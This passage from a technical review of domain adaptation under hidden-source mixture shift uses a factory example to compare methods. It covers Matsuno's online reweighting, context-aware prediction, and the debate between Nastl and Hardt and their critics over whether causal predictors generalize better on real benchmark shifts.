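In the factory example, A makes 80% of the hot parts and B makes 80% of the cool ones, so η is 0.8 and the expression equals 0.33, which is too large to be very useful. If each factory made a few parts at a temperature the other never produced, η would be 1 and the sources would be exactly identifiable, even if the factories overlapped at every other temperature. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when x has many informative features. This is plausible for images, but as Storkey remarked, the shift also matters less when the sources are easy to distinguish.

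Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, consider proxies that cannot distinguish all the sources. Suppose a third factory, C, paints its parts the same way as B. Their method treats B and C as one group, and it needs training environments that differ enough in how they mix the groups. This is weaker than requiring a proxy that separates every source. But any differences between sources that affect failure must still be differences between groups. If C's parts fail more often than B's and C replaces B, the change cannot be detected from the colors.

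Their method also selects which proxies to collect, since they assume each one takes an expert's time. It uses a few outcomes from the new environment. The table gives its mean squared error under the largest shift they tested.

| Data | A few new outcomes, no proxies | Tsai and colleagues | Rahiminasab and colleagues | All the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
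| Synthetic, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Prashant and colleagues' method had an error of 0.473 on the data with a discrete proxy. The new method had the lowest error of the practical methods on all five datasets, but on only two under the smallest shift. The comparison also favors the new method, because Tsai and colleagues designed theirs to work without new outcomes. Even in the health and census data, the sources, proxies and outcomes were simulated.

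On both synthetic datasets, a model trained on a few new outcomes beat the method of Tsai and colleagues at every size of shift. On the data with a discrete proxy, it also beat the method of Prashant and colleagues every time. This supports Storkey's advice to obtain some outcomes from the new setting, at least when the proxies are poor.

### Reading the environment from a batch of inputs

A buyer with records from many past supplies could train a model to learn how a supply's failure rates relate to its share of hot parts, without using the theory of sources. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* analyzes predictors of this kind. One neural network summarizes a batch of unlabeled inputs from the same environment, ignoring their order. A second network predicts the outcome from the summary and the input of interest. For the buyer, the summary could be the share of hot parts. The model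 would learn to predict a failure rate of 0.34 for a hot part when 50% of the batch is hot, and 0.68 when 26% is hot.

The analysis gives three criteria:

1. The batch provides information about the outcome beyond what the input itself provides.
2. The batch provides information about the environment beyond what the input provides.
3. The environment provides information about the outcome beyond what the input provides.

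The first criterion is the goal. The other two are necessary for it because a batch can help only if it reveals something about the environment that matters for the outcome. If the batch identifies the environment exactly, the third criterion is sufficient.

However, the second and third criteria together do not guarantee the first. Suppose that A and B always run the same share of their parts hot, and that this share rises in summer. A batch then reveals the season, so the second criterion holds. The mix of factories affects the failure rates, so the third holds too. But the batch carries no information about the mix, and the season does not affect the failure rate at a given temperature, so the batch does not improve the prediction.

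Under simple covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in every environment, so the third criterion fails and no batch, however large, can help. The second criterion fails if a single input already reveals its environment. In tests on two image collections, context did not improve predictions, as expected from the criteria. In one collection, a single image was almost always enough to identify its environment. In the other, it was not, but even the true environment label did not improve predictions.

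Context helped in a toy example with five environments, where x and y rose together in each environment but moved in opposite directions in the pooled data. It also helped in environments left out of training. Reddy and colleagues found much the same in a similar simulation. Invariant risk minimization, Group DRO and a linear regression on x alone all learned the wrong sign. Adding each environment's mean, spread and quantiles of x gave the right sign, and adding an informative proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

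On real data, the improvement in prediction was small. Two models of bicycle rentals, one with context and one without, were trained on every season except winter. In the seasons used for training, their squared errors were 2.09 with context and 2.21 without, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Both models did much worse in winter, with errors of 5.7 and 6.1.

But the batch summaries could be used to detect that winter was new. A detector that measured how far a batch's summary lay from those in the training data separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly (an AUROC of 100%, against 58% for single inputs). In another test, on images whose color was a misleading clue, the researchers used this detector to switch between an ordinary model and one that relied only on shape. The combination scored 84% on familiar data and 73% on new data, whereas the ordinary model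 scored 85% and 10%. The detector uses only the covariates, though, so it would miss a change in failure rates that left the temperatures unchanged.

### Following the mix over time

The context-aware work uses "source component shift" for any case in which the environment affects both x and y. Matsuno uses the term only when the sources are fixed and their weights change, so only the weights have to be learned for a new environment. The broader definition also allows a new environment to have a relation between x and y that never occurred in training.

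Matsuno's 2025 method takes advantage of this. With hₛ(x) as the average outcome in source s and P_t(s) as the source's share at time t, the best prediction is

f_t(x) = Σₛ hₛ(x) P_t(s) P(x|s) / Σₛ P_t(s) P(x|s)

This is another way of writing the adjustment formula. Only the shares depend on time, so the method learns everything else from past data.

The offline stage uses expectation maximization, as Storkey and Sugiyama did, but with neural networks as the predictors and a single Gaussian distribution for each source's covariates. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the shares between neighboring points in time. The method tries two to ten sources and keeps the number that gives the best fit to held-out data.

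In the online stage, the method predicts one outcome at a time, observes the true value, and adjusts the shares to reduce the error. Since nobody knows how fast the mix will change, the method runs 11 copies of the procedure at different speeds and gives more weight to those that have done better so far.

Matsuno describes this stage as online convex optimization, but the squared error here is not a convex function of the parameters that set the shares. It stays bounded however extreme those parameters become, and a convex function can do that only if it is constant. The field's usual guarantees on the total error therefore do not apply directly, and the support for the online stage comes from the experiments.

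In each experiment, Matsuno took 4,000 consecutive points from a dataset, cut out five blocks of about 200 points, and moved them to the end as test data. The table gives the total squared error on the test data, averaged over 30 trials.

| Dataset | Best rival method | Matsuno's method |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 421.9 | 137.6 |
| Tetouan | 119.8 | 51.4 |
| Seoul bike | 307.8 | 318.6 |
| Solar | 155.6 | 167.0 |
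| PM 2.5 | 354.5 | 396.5 |
| Birmingham | 132.3 | 159.4 |

The method reduced the error by 67% and 57% on the first two datasets. It did significantly worse than the best competing method on Birmingham, and the differences on the other three datasets were not significant. In a second test, Matsuno ran the competing methods without training new models on the test data. His method then had the lowest error on five datasets and was practically tied on the sixth, which suggests that the offline stage had learned useful components.

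Moving the blocks favors the method, because each test block came from between two stretches of training data and probably resembles them. Nobody knows whether these datasets consist of fixed sources with changing weights. The method also requires each outcome soon after its prediction, which is realistic for hourly bicycle rentals, but a buyer who has to wait a year to see which parts fail would get the new proportions too late.

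### Sources missing from the training data

Each method depends on different information, so each can fail in its own way.

| Method | Needed from the new setting | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Covariates | A concept that misses part of the effect of x, or a proxy that depends on more than the source |
| Tsai and colleagues | Covariates and proxies, plus concepts in one version | Training environments that are too few or too similar |
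| Prashant and colleagues | Covariates | Sources that overlap heavily at every x |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Covariates, proxies and a few outcomes | A change among sources that the proxy cannot distinguish |
| Context-aware prediction | A batch of covariates from one environment | A change in the mix that leaves the covariates the same |
| Matsuno | Covariates and prompt outcomes | Late outcomes, or a change within a source |

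A source that never occurred in training is a more general problem, because reweighting the old sources cannot represent it. Suppose factory C supplies the entire new order, runs 26% of its parts hot, and has a failure rate of 0.1. The adjustment formula treats the order as 10% from A and 90% from B, so it predicts 612 failures in 1,000 parts, but only 100 occur.

The buyer can sometimes tell from the estimates that something other than the shares has changed. If 90% of the new parts ran hot, the estimate of A's share would be 117%, which is impossible. Comparing estimates from a second covariate also helps. If half of C's parts were blue, the estimate of A's share would be 50% based on color but 10% based on temperature. But if C's parts resembled a mix of A's and B's in every recorded covariate, the buyer could detect the change only from the failures of C's parts.

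A missing source is easier to handle when other information limits which group it could be. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) divides the data by a binary outcome and a binary background variable, and assumes that one of the four combinations is absent from training. The background variable is available in the new data. In the buyer's case, it could be color, and the old records might contain no blue parts that failed. The new blue parts are then a mixture of failures and survivors, and the old records show the covariate pattern only for the survivors. Under suitable conditions, the buyer can estimate how many new blue parts fit that pattern and attribute the rest to failure. This works because only one group is missing and its color is known, whereas parts from an unexpected factory could be any color and could either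 fail or survive.

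## Causal predictors tested on real shifts, 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence for adapting to a new mix of sources comes from simulations, in which researchers create the sources. Starting in 2024, several research teams tested predictors on real shifts between states, hospitals or social groups. Predictors that used only causes did worse than predictors that used every available covariate, and researchers disagreed about whether hidden sources were the reason.

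### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), ran the largest of these tests. Their 16 tasks come from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and include predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted. For each task, they train a predictor in some environments and test it in a new one. They test the income predictor on New England, for example, after training it on other parts of the United States.

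Nastl and Hardt sorted the covariates with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

| Label | Condition | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | Is causal, or influences the outcome but may also be influenced by it, or is a plausible but uncertain cause | Obesity, diet, physical activity |
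| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly influences it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

Obesity is only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.

For each set of covariates, they trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and robust methods such as Group DRO, with 50 settings of each. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also tried invariant risk minimization (IRM) and four related causal methods. They chose among the settings by accuracy in the training environments. The main comparison used 42,000 trained models.

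In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all the covariates had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. The last column of the table gives the approximate range of accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot for the new environment. This range includes a baseline that always gives the same answer.

| Task | New environment | Causal covariates | Arguably causal | All | Accuracy |
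|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 | 60–80% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 | 95–96% |
| Hospital mortality | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 | 87–89% |
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 4 | 17 | 25 | 82.5–83.5% |

The choice of covariates therefore matters a great deal for predicting income and much less for the other three outcomes.

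In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new environment when predictors used all the covariates than when they used only the causal ones. Hospital mortality was the only task where the drop was smaller with the causal covariates, and there the causal predictor made the same prediction for everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal covariates, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and the other causal methods never beat standard methods trained on the arguably causal covariates.

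Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified a cause in only one. The empty results on the other five are consistent with a changing hidden source but do not prove that there was one.

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory of causal prediction. They accept its worst-case guarantees but question whether its assumptions hold in data like these. In their view, supporters of causal methods now have to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

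The study's strictest causal predictors differ greatly from those in the theory, which use every direct cause. For income, they use only age, gender, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, partly because income can also affect whether people can pay for college. A predictor of income that omits a person's job is bound to do badly, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal predictors essentially made the same prediction for everyone. The arguably causal covariates make a fairer comparison. With them, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all the covariates in 15 tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence that discarding covariates reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether causal relations are more stable than others.

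### Why accuracy can miss a shift

Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features might work because, if all the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one also makes the fewest in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, as in simple covariate shift, but it is false in the factory example. Every combination of temperature and failure occurs both in the supply with equal shares and in the supply with 90% from B, so each supply is a positive reweighting of the other. But the classifier that makes the fewest errors labels hot parts "will survive" in the old supply, where 34% of them fail, and "will fail" in the new one, where 68% do.

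The best label changes only when the risk crosses 50%. If a new mix raised the failure rate of every kind of part from 5% to 15%, "will survive" would still be the best label for all of them, although the buyer would have three times as many failures. Accuracy on the unemployment task can barely reveal such a change, because a predictor that gives everyone the same answer is already right about 95% of the time. Nastl and Hardt confirmed their findings with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, but that measure also doesn't detect changes in risk that leave the labels the same.

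### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the supposedly causal covariates had unstable relations with the outcome. They examined three tasks in which the causal predictors had done especially badly: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of how much each covariate's relation with the outcome changed between environments. In the income task, the relations for place of birth and race changed a lot, although both covariates were labelled causal. In the public insurance task, the relations for age and for difficulties with memory or sight also changed a lot. The relations for many non-causal covariates barely changed, so a predictor with all the covariates could rely on stable relations that were unavailable to the causal predictor.

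Machlanski and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic data from the equation

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise

Here x is the causal covariate, the rs are the non-causal covariates, and s is 1 in training. The predictor that used all the covariates did better when s was still 1 in the new environment, and the causal predictor did better when s had become −1.

The errors are easy to work out if the covariates are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the bs add up to k. The causal predictor ignores the rs, so its expected squared error is 1 + s²k. The other predictor uses the coefficients from training, so its error is 1 + (1 − s)²k. With k = 1, this gives:

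| s in the new environment | Causal covariate only | All covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The causal predictor performs better once the non-causal relation falls below half of its strength in training, even if the relation does not reverse.

One odd feature of the example is that the rs appear in the equation that generates y. If the equation describes a mechanism, the rs are causes of y and the shift is a change in that mechanism. They could be non-causal only if they were proxies for something else, such as a hidden cause.

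Machlanski and colleagues suggest that a "causal" covariate might be unstable because Nastl and Hardt mislabeled it or because unmeasured confounders affect its relation with the outcome. They also criticize the study for not checking stability before selecting covariates. But such a check can reject a true cause when a hidden source changes, as it would with temperature in the buyer's case. A check that tested one covariate at a time would reject temperature even when the parts carried factory stamps.

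Other results also count against mislabeling as the main explanation. If a few mislabeled covariates had made the causal predictors worse, removing them should have helped. Nastl and Hardt removed the causal covariates one at a time, and a reduced set beat the full set of covariates in only one task. They also tried 500 random subsets per task, and the few that did better were all in that same task. That task is to predict whether a student at a new school will solve a problem correctly. Predictions improved when the predictor left out which skill the problem tested, even though the skill obviously affects the answer. One possible reason is that schools differ in how well they have taught each skill, but Nastl and Hardt do not settle the question.

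Unmeasured confounders fit the pattern better. Place of birth and race are related to income partly through family wealth and local job markets, which vary by region. If these factors differ in New England, the relation changes there even if place of birth and race do affect income. But the relation would also change if New England's employers treated applicants differently, which would be a change in mechanism. The plots look the same in both cases.

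Machlanski and colleagues note that some of the shifts may have been too small for causal prediction to help. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal predictors did better only after a strong shift.

### The argument that confounding is to blame

Reddy and colleagues (2025, published at ICLR 2026) argue that hidden confounding explains why methods designed for shifts do no better than ordinary training, and why extra covariates help. They use mutual information, I(a;b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero if a and b are independent. I(a;b|c) is the same quantity when c is already known, averaged over the values of c.

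Let φ be the features that a model extracts from x, ŷ its prediction and E the environment. The model computes ŷ from φ, so the prediction contains all the information that φ has about y, minus whatever the model fails to use:

I(y;ŷ) = I(φ;y) − I(φ;y|ŷ)

The chain rule for mutual information brings in the environment in two ways:

I(φ;y) = I(φ;y|E) + I(y;E) − I(y;E|φ)

I(φ;y) = I(φ;y|E) + I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|y)

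Reddy and colleagues average these two equations and substitute the result into the first one:

I(y;ŷ) = I(φ;y|E) + ½[I(y;E) + I(φ;E) − I(y;E|φ) − I(φ;E|y)] − I(φ;y|ŷ)

The term I(φ;y|E) measures how well the features predict the outcome within an environment. The four terms in brackets measure how much P(y), P(φ), P(y|φ) and P(φ|y) differ between environments.

This decomposition holds for any kind of shift. Their second theorem covers a hidden variable that affects both x and y, where either x causes y or y causes x. It states that the bracket is then zero, which leaves

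I(y;ŷ) = I(φ;y|E) − I(φ;y|ŷ)

The conference slides for *When Shifts Happen*, listed under the lead author's other surname as Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give the same conditions. The paper concludes that a model should learn the relation specific to each environment instead of one that holds in all of them.

The factories meet these conditions, but the formula is wrong for them. Take half the data from the supply with equal shares and half from the one with 90% from B. Let φ be the temperature itself, and let the model make different predictions for hot and cool parts, so that it leaves no information unused. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the quantities are:

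| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| I(x;y) | 0.0041 |
| I(x;y\|E) | 0.0086 |
| I(y;E) | 0.0186 |
| I(y;E\|x) | 0.0230 |
| I(x;E) | 0.0310 |
| I(x;E\|y) | 0.0354 |

The theorem equates the first two rows, but the second is more than twice the first.

The mistake is in the proof, which relies on two inequalities. For the case where x causes y, Reddy and colleagues argue from the causal graph that I(φ;E) ≤ I(φ;E|y) and that I(y;E) ≥ I(y;E|φ). But by the chain rule, I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|y) = I(y;E) − I(y;E|φ). The first inequality holds only if this difference is zero or less, and the second only if it is zero or more, so both hold only when it is exactly zero. For the factories it is −0.0044, so the second inequality fails. The simplified formula is correct for some representations, such as one that maps every part to the same value, but not for all.

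The practical advice does not depend on the theorem. A single predictor for both supplies loses the difference between 0.0086 and 0.0041 nats, which a separate predictor for each supply would keep. But the buyer must still know which relation applies to the next supply. Prashant and colleagues address this by estimating the new mix from the covariates, and Reddy and colleagues see their own theory as support for such methods.

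They also argue that non-causal covariates help when they carry information about the hidden confounder, because P(y|x) then changes less between environments. For the factories, the change in the conditional distribution of failure falls from 0.023 to 0.009 nats if the buyer records paint color as well as temperature, as long as neither factory changes its paint.

### Tests for hidden confounding

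Reddy and colleagues then looked for hidden confounding in eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used. They estimated how much the four distributions changed between environments.

| Dataset | P(x\|y): I(x;E\|y) | P(y): I(y;E) | P(x): I(x;E) | P(y\|x): I(y;E\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 2.059 |
| Diabetes | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.132 |
| Student answers | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.367 |

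All four estimates were significantly above zero in every dataset. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden confounding, because a change in a confounder can alter all four distributions. But a new mechanism combined with new covariates can also alter all four.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. The outcomes have two values, so I(y;E|x) cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, but the estimate is about 2 in seven of the eight datasets. The chain rule requires I(x;E|y) − I(x;E) to equal I(y;E|x) − I(y;E), but for income the first difference is 0.02 and the second is 1.98. These figures therefore cannot show how much P(y|x) changed. The estimator may be inaccurate for a mixture of discrete and continuous variables.

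Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. For the food stamps dataset, it suggested each state's economic policies, which could affect both household income and who receives food stamps. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the data provide no test of it.

Their comparison of accuracies is more informative. The table gives averages over the new environments.

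| Method | Causal covariates | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, a related causal method | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with the causal covariates alone, as Nastl and Hardt had found. But most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal covariates, and adding the rest then slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. Clearly non-causal covariates therefore give only a small advantage in these averages, which come from randomly chosen settings. After tuning on five datasets, the neural network averaged 80.9%, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. On income, the tuned neural network scored 82.9% in the training environments and 81.5% in New England, while IRM scored 67.9% and 60.2%.

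*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, argues that boosting does well because it implicitly sorts the data into environments where the relation is stable under hidden confounding. If so, boosted trees recover something like the hidden sources without any labels. XGBoost beat the neural network with all the covariates by 1.6 percentage points in the training environments and 3.7 in the new ones. The larger lead after the shift is consistent with this explanation, but part of the lead existed before any shift.

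### A hidden cause and its proxy

Zuo and Wang explain the value of non-causal covariates with an example that is small enough to solve by hand:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. C₁ is hidden, C₂ is an observed cause of Y, and X is a proxy for C₁ that has no effect on Y.

Suppose a predictor learns from data without shift. With C₂ alone, the best prediction of Y is C₂. The error is C₁ plus the noise in Y, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. With X as well, the predictor can compute X + C₂, which equals C₁ plus the noise in X. C₁ and this noise have equal variance, so the best guess of C₁ is half the sum, and the best prediction of Y is C₂ + ½(X + C₂). The error now consists of half of C₁, half the noise in X and all the noise in Y, so the expected squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

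If the mean of C₁ then moves by d, the first predictor misses the whole change and the second misses half of it. Extra noise in X affects only the second predictor, which passes on half of that noise.

| Change after training | Error with C₂ | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ moves by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| X gains noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| C₂ gains noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 |

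The change in C₁ is a mixture component shift with a continuous source, because only the distribution of the hidden variable changes. The causal predictor does worse under a shift of this kind of any size, and its disadvantage grows with d. Extra noise in X changes the mechanism that produces a covariate, and under that shift the causal predictor does better once d² exceeds 2. Nastl and Hardt's results match this example if the shifts in their tasks mostly changed hidden causes and left the proxies intact. They also match it if there was little shift of any kind, because the predictors rank the same way in that case.

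In Zuo and Wang's simulations, the training data already contain shifts, so the predictor's weight on X differs from ½, its value without shifts. The weight is V/(V + q), where V is the variance of C₁ in the pooled training data and q is the average variance of the noise in X. It rises when the mean of C₁ differs between training environments and falls when some environments have extra noise in X.

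New covariates are not always enough to identify which shift has occurred. Adding noise of variance 4 to C₁ changes the joint distribution of C₂ and X in exactly the same way as adding it to X. The error with the proxy is 2.5 in both cases, but the error without it is 6 if the noise enters C₁ and 2 if it enters X.

Zuo and Wang's method uses summaries of the new covariates to decide which covariates to include. It fits one predictor for each set of covariates, using all the training data, and chooses among these predictors with a rule that minimizes the average error over the training environments. For datasets with many covariates, a second version gives each covariate a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the environment. Zuo and Wang tested the method on bicycle rentals, with each of 730 days as an environment, and on census incomes, with 51 states and similar territories as environments.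 The table gives mean squared errors in environments left out of training.

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Not tested |
| Least squares with all covariates | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Zuo and Wang's method | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Predictor with coefficients that vary by environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

In the income task, the method's error was only 0.4% lower than that of least squares, and Zuo and Wang point out that the differences are small relative to the variation between groups of test states. In the bicycle rental task, invariant causal prediction never found an invariant set, so it predicted the training average for every hour.

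The predictor in the last row did best on both datasets, which supports the advice to learn relations specific to each environment. But it is also riskier. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summaries of the census data with simple fixed ones, its error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's covariates were unlike those of any training state. Their own method had an error of 0.615 with the same fixed summaries. That method can only choose among or weaken relations learned from the pooled data, so it has less room to go wrong in an unfamiliar environment.

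### Changes in proportions or in mechanisms

The researchers did not observe the sources behind the shift in any of these real datasets. Mixture component shift is therefore an inference from the predictors' behavior, and the way the benchmarks define their environments makes that inference harder. In the unemployment task, the new environment consists of people without a high school diploma, and the training data includes no such people. The shift would still be a change in proportions if hidden sources, such as types of local economy, occurred in both groups in different proportions and fully accounted for the difference between the groups. But a diploma may itself affect who gets a job, in which case reweighting the training data would not be enough.

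When researchers know what changed, they usually learned it from people who knew how the data arose. Nastl and Hardt describe two medical cases. In records from 78 hospitals, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A predictor trained on these records might recommend treating them at home, without the care that kept them alive. In the other case, a hospital database changed its record system in 2008, which was a domain shift in Storkey's sense. Predictors trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, while predictors that grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity lost much less accuracy. Neither case was a change in proportions, but Nastl and Hardt chose both as promising applications for causal methods, so the cases do not show how common each kind of shift is.

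Changes in causal effects are just as hard to interpret. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California, and take this as a sign that causal relations are often local. In the factories, however, a new mix changed the average effect of heat but not the effect within either factory. Similarly, if some kinds of pupil benefit more than others from small classes, different shares of these pupils could explain the gap between the states. Testing this would require estimating the effect for each kind of pupil.

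Data from several environments with known outcomes would allow a stricter test. If there are only two sources and only their shares change, two environments with different mixes determine what every other environment can look like. For example, the buyer might receive a third supply in which 38% of parts run hot, halfway between the 50% and 26% of the first two. Its joint distribution must also be halfway between theirs, so 55% of its cool parts and 46% of its hot parts should fail. If 60% of the hot parts in a large order failed instead, something other than the mix of A and B must have changed. Testing for more sources requires more environments, and the census data have 51. Failing the test would rule out a small number of fixed sources, but passing it would not prove that the sources exist, because mechanisms could happen to change in a way that produces the same pattern.

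Recording a suspected source would give more direct evidence. If the relation between the covariates and income differed between New England and the rest of the country, but became the same once the data included each person's industry, a change in the mix of industries would be a good explanation. Reddy and colleagues found a roughly similar result when they gave XGBoost more covariates. Their estimate of the change in P(y|x) fell in 89% of the comparisons, as it should if the added covariates carry information about a hidden source. But the same estimate exceeded its theoretical maximum in seven of the eight datasets, so the result is weak evidence that the proportions of hidden sources had changed.
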